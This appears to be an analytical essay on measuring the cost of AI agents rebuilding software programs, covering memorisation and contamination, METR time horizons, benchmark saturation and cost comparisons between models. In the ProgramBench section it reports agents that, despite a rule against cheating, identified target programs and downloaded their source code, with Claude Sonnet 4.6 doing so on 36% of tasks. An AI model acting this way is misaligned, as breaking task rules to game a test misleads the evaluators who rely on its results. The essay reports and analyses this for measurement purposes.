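Exact copying can make code worse. Most programs contain bugs, and a copy that prints the right answer where the original prints a wrong one fails the test. The engineer who tried MirrorCode's tasks by hand had to spoil a clean design to reproduce such bugs. An agent uses tokens on the same work, so the cost of an exact copy includes reproducing bugs that a customer would rather have fixed.

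## How much of the success is memory of public code?

Epoch AI asked Claude to rebuild gotree without its source code, but that code is public, so Claude may have read it in training. Contamination occurs when a result is inflated because the model saw the target program's code or tests in training. In a cost series, contamination makes rebuilding look cheaper than it would be for a program the model had never seen.

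Public code can help a model rebuild a program in several ways. The model may have memorized the source code almost word for word. It may have memorized the documentation and published tests, or only have learned how programs of that kind usually work. An agent may also find the source code during the job, for example by downloading it. Evaluators can block the download, but the model still has whatever it learned in training.

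### What a "clean-room" claim rules out

A "clean room" rewrite reproduces a program without copying its code. One group studies the original and writes down what it does. Another group, which has never seen the source code, writes a new program from that description.

Carlini called his C compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it, and so could not download the source code of GCC or any other compiler. But the main condition of a clean room is that the writers have never seen the original code, and Claude had probably learned from that code in training.

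Cutting off the internet doesn't always prevent lookups either. In early versions of ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compiled each original program on the system where agents would later try to rebuild it, then had a model delete the source code. The model often missed hidden files and stored copies of libraries, which agents found during the task. The team now compiles the original on a separate system and copies over only the finished program. It also wipes the project's change history, which could reveal the project's name.

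The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, tried a stricter procedure on a smaller job, an emulator for the Z80 processor found in many early home computers. One Claude session collected documentation about the chip from the internet and kept only the facts. He deleted that session, in case it had come across any source code, and had a new one write the emulator offline while he watched. The new session took 20 to 30 minutes and produced 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding test programs. He then told Claude Code and Codex that the code was probably stolen and had them compare it with the major existing emulators. They found no evidence of copying.

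Starting a new session cleared the conversation, including what Claude had read that day, but left everything it had learned in training. The search for copied code is better evidence, though it depends on how well the two agents could recognise a disguised copy. antirez suggests repeating the experiment without giving the agent any documentation, which would help to show how much it already knew, but he hasn't found the time to do it.

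### What happens when agents can look up the code

A program's help text is usually enough to identify it. In an early ProgramBench trial with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project a program came from and downloaded the source code from GitHub.

In the later trial, which allowed internet access but banned cheating, Yang and colleagues had nine AI judges from three model families read the record of each run. The team counted a run as cheating if at least five judges found a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated most often, on 36% of tasks, while the much weaker GPT-5 mini cheated on 1%.

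For the three models other than GPT-5 mini, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks, partly because the rule was hard to apply to borderline cases. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. On another task, it read the project's published programming reference online, and most judges said this was not cheating.

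Looking up source code could badly distort a cost series. Suppose a rebuild costs $300 without a lookup and $30 when the model finds the source code. If models find the code in 1% of runs, the average cost is about $297. If they find it in 36%, the average is about $203, almost a third lower, with no improvement in rebuilding without lookups. The stronger models cheated more in this trial, so a series measured with internet access could show this kind of false progress. Blocking internet access is an easy way to avoid it.

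### How much code models can reproduce from memory

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers recovered long, nearly word-for-word passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. But the researchers were deliberately trying to extract the text, while an agent rebuilding a program has a different task.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how much code four openly available models had memorised. They gave each model the first line of a function from its training data and some of the code before it, then had the model write the rest of the function. They gave the same prompt to an earlier version of the model, saved before the stage of training that used this data. A function counted as memorised only if the later version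 reproduced it and the earlier one didn't. This separates memorised code from code that any competent model would have written.

By this standard, the models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of functions almost word for word. They reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in code that looked different. To find these, an AI agent ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and checked that at least 80% of the results matched. For the largest model, comparing the text alone missed 92% of the functions the agent identified. Checking a rebuilt program for copied lines can therefore miss most of what the model remembered.

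These rates are too low for a model to reproduce a whole program from memory. An agent that had memorized 4% of the functions would still have to write the other 96%, although the saving could exceed 4% if the memorized functions were the hard ones. The rates come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The models that rebuild whole programs are probably much larger, and larger models memorize more. The 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the behaviour of 20% to 70% more functions than the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

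Models remember some famous code far better than ordinary code. Meeus and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bug-fixing tasks, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes almost exactly. Such fixes are usually much shorter than a program, but the case shows that a model's average recall of ordinary functions is a poor predictor of how well it remembers a well-known program.

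In a closer comparison, *ReproBAIT* (2026) had agents rebuild three biological AI tools. Some agents received the full paper describing the tool and others only its abstract. An AI judge searched the records of 72 attempts for details that the agent could not have got from the material supplied. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 attempts and possible evidence in 17 more. PMPNN, one of the three tools, accounted for 17 of these 24 attempts.

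The researchers also measured how much of the new code consisted of long stretches identical to the original. For PMPNN, the average was 6.3% when Claude Opus 5 had only the abstract and at most 2.7% for every other combination of model and material. For a second tool, no attempt they measured exceeded 0.3%. The judge may have overstated recall, because it flagged slightly more attempts when the agent had the full paper, which could have supplied the details. Both measures still suggest that memory helps much more with some programs than with others, so no single correction factor would work for a whole set of targets.

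### Does memory explain the successful rebuilds?

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation was not the main reason for the results, but doesn't rule out that it helped.

The successes suggest that models can rebuild programs they have not memorised. Otherwise, they should have failed on the programs that passed the memorisation screen. The failures are weaker evidence, because models are more likely to memorise popular programs, which may also be larger and harder to rebuild. A memorised program could still be easier to rebuild than an equally complex one that the model had never seen.

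The screen does not show whether memory lowers the cost of a rebuild, which matters more for a cost index. Memory could halve that cost without changing whether the agent succeeds. Detecting this would require comparing the cost of rebuilding memorised and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty, and a handful of programs would not be enough.

Public source code doesn't guarantee success. According to Import AI, models solved 17 of MirrorCode's 25 programs at least once, and struggled most with ruff, a popular open-source tool for checking Python code. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at costs of $100 to $400. Gotree is written in Go, so a model writing it in another language could not have simply recited the source.

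To test the effect of language, Yang and colleagues forbade agents to use the original program's language. If the models had relied on reciting source code, all their scores should have dropped. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 got noticeably worse, but three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models barely changed.

This experiment is hard to interpret for two reasons. Agents had already chosen a different language in half of the original runs, so the rule affected only the other half, and averaging over all runs would roughly halve any effect. The rule also raised Python's share of runs from 36% to 51%, and the GPT models may have done better because they write better Python than Rust or C. Opus may have done worse because it had picked the most suitable language the first time, rather than because it could no longer recite code.

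The experiment is therefore decent evidence against heavy word-for-word copying by most of these models. It is weak evidence about subtler kinds of memory, because a model that remembers how a program handles an unusual case can write the same logic in any language.

Hidden tests offer less protection against memorization than they seem to, because some of MirrorCode's come from the original programs' public test suites, which the model may have seen in training. The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests was also told to reuse existing ones. Both benchmarks include newly written tests too, which the model is less likely to have seen.

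### What the compiler and vinext add

In both companies' projects, the model had clearly learned a great deal about its target in training. Faulkner writes that the Next.js interface is "all over the training data", and he lists this as one of the conditions without which vinext would not have worked nearly as well. Cloudflare's $1,100 is therefore a poor guide to the cost of copying an obscure framework, even one of the same size.

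The evidence about the C compiler is more mixed. In Lattner's view, Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He also found that the compiler's internal representation of a program resembles LLVM's. But some of the resemblance arose because Carlini had told the agents to use static single assignment, a standard form that LLVM also uses, in which each variable receives a value only once.

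The compiler also accepts many invalid programs, which is evidence against wholesale copying. The Shape of Code found, for example, that it accepts programs that declare the same variable twice in one place. GCC rejects them, and a faithful translation of GCC would have included that check.

antirez makes a similar argument from the unfinished assembler. Writing an assembler is largely mechanical, so a model that could unpack whole programs from memory should have found it easy. The argument has some force, but the agents started on the assembler late, so lack of time may explain its bugs equally well. His own project gives better support. While writing the Z80 emulator, Claude added one class of instructions at a time and used tests to find and fix its mistakes, which would have been unnecessary if it had been reciting finished code.

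### Bias in the level and bias in the trend

A model's memory of public code can make every cost in a series too low without changing how fast the costs fall. Suppose that remembering a public program always cuts the cost of rebuilding it by a third. If the cost of rebuilding an equally difficult unfamiliar program falls from $3,000 to $300, the cost of rebuilding the public one falls from $2,000 to $200. Both costs fall by a factor of ten.

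The trend overstates AI progress if newer models benefit more from memory than older ones did. In the invented example below, the private program is not in any model's training data.

| | Older model | Newer model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public program | $2,000 | $200 | 10 times cheaper |
| Private program | $3,000 | $750 | 4 times cheaper |
| Public cost as a share of private cost | 67% | 27% | |

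If memory explains the whole difference, the public series overstates the improvement by a factor of 2.5. The true factor could be lower, because the two programs may differ in other ways. For example, the private one might have fewer tests to guide the agent, which would leave less room for savings.

The error would grow as the forecast extended further. If the two models came out a year apart, the public program's cost halved every 3.6 months and the private program's every six months. Someone who applied the public trend to the private program for another year would predict a cost of $75, whereas the private program's own trend would give $187.50.

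The benefit of memory could grow, because larger models remember more code and companies keep adding to their training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that recent benchmark gains come partly from real improvement and partly from a build-up of test questions, and equivalent material, in the training data.

Publishing a rebuild makes the task less useful as a repeatable test, because later models may have trained on the solution. Carlini released the source code of his C compiler, which is written in Rust, so a later model given his task may have trained on a program written to almost the same requirements. Similarly, a model asked to translate Bun's old Zig code could now have seen the finished Rust version. antirez expects later models to train on his emulator too, and welcomes it.

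Extra versions of a program may also make its logic easier for a model to memorize. In one of Meeus and colleagues' models, the Python functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different code had an average of 83 closely related functions in the training data, compared with 14 for those it did not reproduce. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a program with many public imitations is a worse target for rebuilding than one with few.

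Other changes could reduce the benefit of remembering public code. As models get better at working out a program's behaviour by running it, remembering its code helps them less. AI companies also remove duplicates from their training data, although they may miss versions that do the same thing in different code. The published evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger for the cost of rebuilding software. Finding out would require tracking that cost for public and unfamiliar programs over the same period.

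### How to reduce contamination

The table shows how well each precaution protects against the different uses of public code.

| Precaution | Memory of the source code | Memory of tests and documentation | Looking up the source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | None | None | Good |
| Rare programming language | Partial | None | None |
| Altered behaviour | Partial | Good | Partial |
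| Program newer than the training data | Good | Good | None |
| Program never published | Good | Good | Good |

The best target for ruling out memory is a program that nobody has published, such as a tool that a company wrote for its own use. MirrorCode's three private targets may not meet this standard, because Epoch AI describes the whole benchmark as based on open-source programs. Keeping a task private may therefore hide which program was chosen and how it is tested, but not keep its code out of training data. Only two of the three private targets are among the 15 programs on the leaderboard. If a model went from always solving both to never solving either, its score would drop by 13 percentage points, so the overall score is weak evidence about contamination. Separate results for the private programs would be more useful, but two programs are too few for a reliable comparison.

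A private program may not stay private once it is used to test a commercial model. The tester has to send the program's documentation and output to the company that runs the model, and Meeus and colleagues note that training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions. The tester would need the company to agree not to train on the test. Keeping the program private also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

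Programs written after a model's training data ends avoid some of these problems, since anyone can inspect them. But a program from this autumn may be absent from the training data of today's models and well represented in that of next year's, so it can't serve as a fixed target for long. The measurer would have to keep adding programs and run at least two generations of models on each one before it entered the training data. New programs may also borrow heavily from old ones. Most of ProgramBench's targets are too old to help, with a median age of 7.9 years, but the youngest was about four months old when Yang and colleagues collected it. Comparing scores on young and old programs of similar size would be a simple first check for memorization.

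Requiring a rare language, such as Ada on the MirrorCode leaderboard, makes copying harder because a model is unlikely to have seen an Ada version of the target program. It can still remember the original's design and edge cases. The cost also depends on how well the model knows Ada, so training the next model on more Ada code would lower the cost for a reason that has little to do with skill at rebuilding software.

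Altering the program is probably the most practical option for a long series. A measurer could change how gotree rounds numbers and handles dates, rename some of its commands, then compile the altered version and generate new tests from it. An agent that relied on its memory of gotree would get those details wrong. The measurer could also compare the cost of rebuilding the two versions. If the changes didn't make the program inherently harder to rebuild, any extra cost for the altered version would be an estimate of what memory had saved. However, a strange combination of rules could make the altered version harder even for an agent with no memory of the original. Remembered code would also still help with the unchanged parts.

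### When memory is part of the skill

None of these precautions removes a model's general knowledge of how software works, and it would be a mistake to try, because programmers learn from existing code too. We don't discount a compiler engineer's work because they have studied GCC. antirez points out that people often download several programs similar to the one they want to write, read them carefully and borrow their ideas. The procedure he imposed on Claude was stricter than that.

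Lattner thinks current AI is very good at "assembling known techniques". He also asks where learning ends and copying begins, but doesn't offer a precise boundary.

When measuring cost, it is practical to separate knowledge that would help with a different program from knowledge that would not. Knowing how compilers usually represent code helps a model write any compiler, including one for a new language, while remembering the exact wording of gotree's error messages helps only with gotree. Memory specific to gotree has little commercial value because anyone can download the program for free. It would be worth paying for mainly when someone needs the same program in another language.

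Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to programs that models have never seen. This is plausible, since much of the work is running the original, finding failures and fixing them. But the costs may not carry over. An agent may be able to rebuild an unfamiliar program yet need three times as many tokens, because it has to discover by experiment what it would have remembered about a familiar one.

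## How does this measure differ from time horizons and benchmark scores?

The cost of a rebuild, a benchmark score and a time horizon can all come from the same data. Whether an agent finishes a job depends on what the job is, how much the agent may spend, and which models exist at the time. One function covers all of this:

P(task, budget, date) = the chance that the best model available on that date completes the task within the budget

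A benchmark score is a model's average chance of success across a fixed set of tasks, given a fixed budget. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A rebuilding cost is the budget a model needs to reach a fixed chance of successfully rebuilding a particular program.

In the invented table below, an older and a newer model attempt to rebuild three programs. The hours are the time a person would need.

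| Model | Budget per attempt | Program A (1 hour) | Program B (8 hours) | Program C (40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | $1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Older | $10 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Older | $100 | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| Newer | $1 | 85% | 40% | 0% |
| Newer | $10 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Newer | $100 | 99% | 95% | 80% |

With $10 per attempt, the older model scores 45% on average and the newer one 75%. At the same budget, the older model has a 50% chance of rebuilding program B and the newer one has a 50% chance of rebuilding program C, so the time horizon rises from 8 hours to 40. An 80% chance of rebuilding B costs $100 per attempt with the older model and $10 with the newer one, a tenfold fall. Rebuilding C has no defined cost for the older model, because it never succeeds.

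Retries change the last of these results. If tests can be used to identify a success and the attempts are independent, three $10 attempts by the older model have an 87.5% chance of producing a copy of B, and four $1 attempts by the newer model have an 87% chance. The cheapest way to pass the 80% mark falls from $30 to $4, a factor of 7.5.

The scores and horizons don't determine that factor. If the newer model had no chance of succeeding at B with a $1 budget, its score and horizon at $10 would not change, but B would cost $10 instead of $4. The horizon also depends on the budget, and the older model's rises from one hour at $1 to eight hours at $10.

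### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because no single benchmark could compare models as far apart as those of 2019 and 2025. The paper uses human working time as the common scale. Its 170 tasks range from picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, which takes a person about three seconds, to projects that take eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

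METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. It used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve is:

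chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, 36% on a two-hour task and 12% on a ten-hour task. That steepness is typical of the models in the paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

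The curve describes the whole collection of tasks and can be badly wrong about any one of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two programs that would take a person equally long to rebuild could therefore have very different costs, and one might have no cost yet because AI can't rebuild it.

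A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the problems between them. By that rule, translating Bun's files in parallel was not a long task, but getting the translated program to work was closer to one. The $165,000 bill is a single total for both kinds of work.

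### From two seconds to a working week

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month for software tasks around the middle of 2029.

Progress has since been faster than that. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This change of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, from 109 days to 89.

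Models soon became too capable for the larger collection too. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that only weeks before this estimate, she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She works at METR and does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but it persuaded her that her forecast was much too low.

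The interval is so wide because the method needs tasks that a model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR acknowledged that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that it needed longer ones. By May, it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

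*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update METR published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.4-fold at the rate Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

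Models did much worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Rebuilding existing software calls for very little judgment, so a low rebuilding cost would not be evidence that a model could do work like designing useful tests.

METR has also begun to measure models on single fixed tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it relied mainly on one task, a challenge to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Each person worked with Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. Like a rebuilding cost,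 this measure fixes the task and the standard of success, but it is in hours of human work instead of dollars.

### How far to trust the horizons

The trend in time horizons is much more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human timings. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human timing were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

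If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which would distort the trend by making the newest models look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

The human scale has other weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human timing, so METR uses an expert's estimate. Cotra says long tasks are more likely to lack a valid timing. Nguyen and Fithian also found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

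The 80% horizon calls for particular caution because it can fall even when a model has become no worse at anything. METR (2026) explains that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, which can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

A time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. In one experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A "one-week task" takes a skilled newcomer a week, but someone who knows the code might finish it in a day. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)*, which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats a horizon as a summary of results on one set of tasks rather than a fixed property of a model.

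*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compared benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that at 80% success they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI ability instead of using METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful. It is still believable that horizons overstate ability at work, because Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on tasks with less structure and poorer feedback. The same objection applies at least as strongly to rebuilding costs, which come from some of the most precisely specified jobs in software.

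### Why benchmark scores run out of room

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%. In the invented table, the newer model scores 75% at a budget of $10, 30 points more than the older one. No successor can gain another 30 points, however much better it is. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Staff at Epoch AI say that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and that a very good one might last a year or two. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023 on which experts checked one another's work, lasted longer than most. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks models saturated it only in the winter of 2025. He considers a saturated benchmark still useful, because it shows that models can already do everything in the test. But it can't show whether the next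 model is better, and building a harder test can cost millions of dollars.

Epoch AI designed MirrorCode partly to escape this problem. Programs range from a few lines of code to tens of millions, so a benchmark of rebuilding tasks can keep adding larger ones. Models still solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark was finished. Adding larger programs also changes the set of tasks, so a score of 60% on the new set can't be compared with 60% on the old one.

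The cost of rebuilding the same program can still change after the score has stopped improving. If a model rebuilt gotree perfectly on every attempt, its score would be 100% whether each attempt cost $250 or $25. Assuming ten tokens a line, writing out gotree's roughly 16,000 lines would cost about $6.40 at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, and reading the manual and running tests would add to this. At today's token prices, the cost could therefore fall by a factor of perhaps 30 or 40. It could fall further only if tokens became cheaper or the agent wrote a shorter program.

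Small budgets make models look less capable than they are, mainly on long tasks. In the invented table, the newer model rebuilds program C four times out of five with $100, but a $1 limit would make the task look impossible for it. The same limit would distort the result for program A much less. Time horizons can be wrong for the same reason, since METR also limits tokens, though it checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough.

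If the budget is very generous, such as $100 per model for program B, the score shows little about whether a model could have done the job for a few dollars. A time horizon doesn't include cost either, and researchers disagree about whether agents' hourly costs are rising as horizons grow.

### How the three measures compare

| | Benchmark score | Time horizon | Rebuilding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
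| Human timings | Not needed | Needed, and hardest to get for long tasks | Not needed |
| Before the first success | Zero | A short horizon, from easier tasks | Undefined |
| Room at the top | None above 100% | Until the long tasks run out | Until the cost nears that of writing the code once |
| Number of tasks | 200 in ProgramBench | 228 in METR's January 2026 collection | One, or several for a general claim |
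| Expense per model | About $760 for Opus 4.7 on ProgramBench | About 1,000 runs and one to two weeks | $251 for one gotree run, about $22,600 for 90 |
| Effect of the scaffold | Changes the success rate | Changes the success rate | Changes the success rate and the tokens used |
| Effect of contamination | Raises the score | Lengthens the horizon, especially through long tasks | Lowers the cost of remembered programs |
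| Ease of understanding | Familiar, but a point has no fixed meaning | Intuitive, but often misread | Easy, but only about one program |

The largest practical difference is that time horizons depend on human timings. At the $120 an hour assumed earlier for an engineer's time, METR's original 2,529 hours would cost about $303,000. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task, so timing a single 40-hour task would cost around $19,000, with no guarantee that any of the four succeed. A month-long task would cost about four times as much. As AI improves, time horizons require longer tasks and become more expensive to measure, while the cost of a fixed rebuild becomes cheaper to measure because the only expense is the rebuild itself.

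*BRIDGE (2026)* describes a way to use fewer human timings. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into hours, and applies the conversion to tasks that nobody has timed. This could save a lot of money on tasks of ordinary length. The conversion would be an extrapolation for tasks longer than any METR has timed, which is where timings are most needed.

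The scaffold affects all three measures by changing which tasks an agent can complete, but it also affects rebuilding cost by changing how much the work costs. If a scaffold makes an agent reread its records twice as often without changing the result, the score and the horizon stay the same while the cost goes up. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one for each model, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out what a model can do. But anyone tracking rebuilding cost over time would have to decide whether a cheaper scaffold counts as AI progress.

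Averaging over many tasks reduces the effects of contamination and luck, but by less than the total number of tasks suggests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original collection had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could considerably lengthen a model's time horizon. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. A cost series based on a single public program would be even more vulnerable to these problems, since a company could train its model on that program alone.

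A benchmark is best for ranking current models cheaply, as long as none of them is near the maximum score. Time horizons are better for describing the long run. They put GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale, whereas a rebuilding series for gotree could include only models able to finish the job, which excludes GPT-2. Time horizons also average over many kinds of technical work, so an improvement that helps with only one program barely affects them.

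Rebuilding cost is better at measuring progress on tasks that AI can already do. In METR's data, a task that every new model completes adds almost nothing to the estimate of the longest horizon, even if the cost of completing it has fallen from $1,000 to $10. That drop may matter more than the first success to someone deciding whether to use an agent for the task.

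## Is the cost of a fixed rebuild falling?

The cost of a fixed rebuild is probably falling. In the two comparisons closest to a fair test, a newer Claude model cost about a third as much as an older one. But both comparisons are small, and in one of them the cost would have risen with a different scaffold.

Measuring a trend requires successive models to rebuild the same program under the same rules. The companies' projects don't provide that comparison. Cloudflare spent $1,100 on vinext in February, and Sumner's agents used $165,000 of tokens on Bun in May. The second bill was 150 times the first because Sumner chose a much bigger job, not because rebuilding software became more expensive in those three months. Published bills may even rise as agents get cheaper, because a company that can port a small program for almost nothing will start to consider porting a large one.

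### The same target with successive models

Carlini gave the same compiler task to successive Claude 4 models. But only the Opus 4.6 compiler, the first that could build Linux, has a published price, so there is no way to see how the cost changed between models. Prices for the earlier attempts would not be comparable anyway, because those compilers could not build Linux.

If the standard were lowered to passing large test suites, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would both qualify, and the amount spent on each to meet it would give a price series with two points. The two prices might not be comparable, though, because Carlini describes his teams of parallel agents as a new approach, and the earlier models may have worked in a different scaffold. There appears to be no public rerun with a later model, and one would now be harder to interpret because later models may have trained on his finished compiler.

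MirrorCode's programs and scaffold are fixed, but Epoch AI's leaderboard ranks models by success rate. The costs Epoch AI quotes, such as $251 for gotree, are for single runs and don't form a series.

ProgramBench comes closer, since Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the same 200 programs in the same scaffold. The cost per near-solve fell from $455 to $127, a 3.6-fold drop. Nearly all of the drop came from Opus 4.7 taking fewer steps, because the cost of each call hardly changed (4.4 cents against 4.1).

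But Opus 4.7 nearly solved only six programs, and Opus 4.6 only five. Almost all the money went on failed attempts, which cost less when an agent stops sooner. The drop in cost therefore partly reflects how early each model stopped.

Extending this series to Claude Fable 5 would have been difficult at first. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a lesser model under the same name. On ProgramBench, every request fell back to another model, so a cost recorded for Fable 5 would have been that model's cost instead.

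Vals AI tests ports by having models translate a fixed set of programs, some of them from the old business language COBOL into Java. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% at about $44 per test, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5% at about $61. If each score is the chance that a port is acceptable, an acceptable port costs about $65 with GPT-6 Astra and $106 with Claude Opus 5. The models come from different companies, so the gap may reflect the choice of supplier more than progress over time.

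### A JavaScript engine from three Claude models

The best same-target comparison is *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026), in which a pseudonymous experimenter had several models write a JavaScript engine in C, each on an identical rented machine. The agents had eight hours, plus about one more to finish, and could not use outside libraries or look at the code of existing engines. Their engines were tested on 91,280 cases from test262, the official JavaScript test suite, so the target was as fixed as if they had been copying a particular program. QuickJS-NG, an engine that people have developed over years, passed 86.2% of the cases.

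Seconds_0 published token counts for the Claude models, so the cost of their runs can be calculated. *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) gives list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, and double that for Fable 5. The costs below assume that Opus 4.7 had the same prices as Opus 4.8, that writing to the cache cost 25% more than ordinary input, and that reading from the cache cost a tenth of the ordinary input price.

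| Model | Tests passed | Tokens written | Tokens stored in cache | Tokens read from cache | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.1% | 6.4 million | 18.0 million | 4.83 billion | $2,690 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 30.3 million | 136.9 million | 2.99 billion | $3,120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 4.9 million | 11.0 million | 0.56 billion | $940 |

How far the cost fell depends on the pass mark. Reaching 65% cost $2,690 with Opus 4.7. Fable 5 must have passed 65% on its way to 98%, so reaching 65% with it cost less than $940, a fall of at least 2.9-fold. At a pass mark of 88.9%, the cost fell at least 3.3-fold from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Only Fable 5 reached 95%, so there is no trend at that pass mark.

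The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. Seconds_0 also ran two of the models in a second set-up, which used maximum effort and told the model to hand out work to parallel agents. Priced in the same way, the results are:

| Model | Ordinary set-up | Parallel set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,120 (88.9%) | $1,310 (92.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | $940 (97.7%) | $1,840 (96.8%) |

Moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 cut the cost by 70% in the ordinary set-up but raised it by 40% in the parallel set-up. When each model used its own cheapest set-up, the cost fell by 28%. All three figures are correct, but someone who tested only one set-up could not have known how much the result depended on it.

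Each of these figures also comes from a single run. When Seconds_0 later repeated a different contest, on making an engine faster, six unchanged set-ups produced quite different results. Some results changed by as much as the effect the repeat was meant to test, and one changed by about twice as much. That contest did not measure cost, so it doesn't supply a margin of error for the table, but it is a good reason not to rely on differences of 20% or 30%.

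These results also don't give a meaningful annual rate. Opus 4.7 was available by April and Fable 5 by June, and a 2.9-fold fall in cost every two months would compound to almost 600-fold in a year, which nobody should expect.

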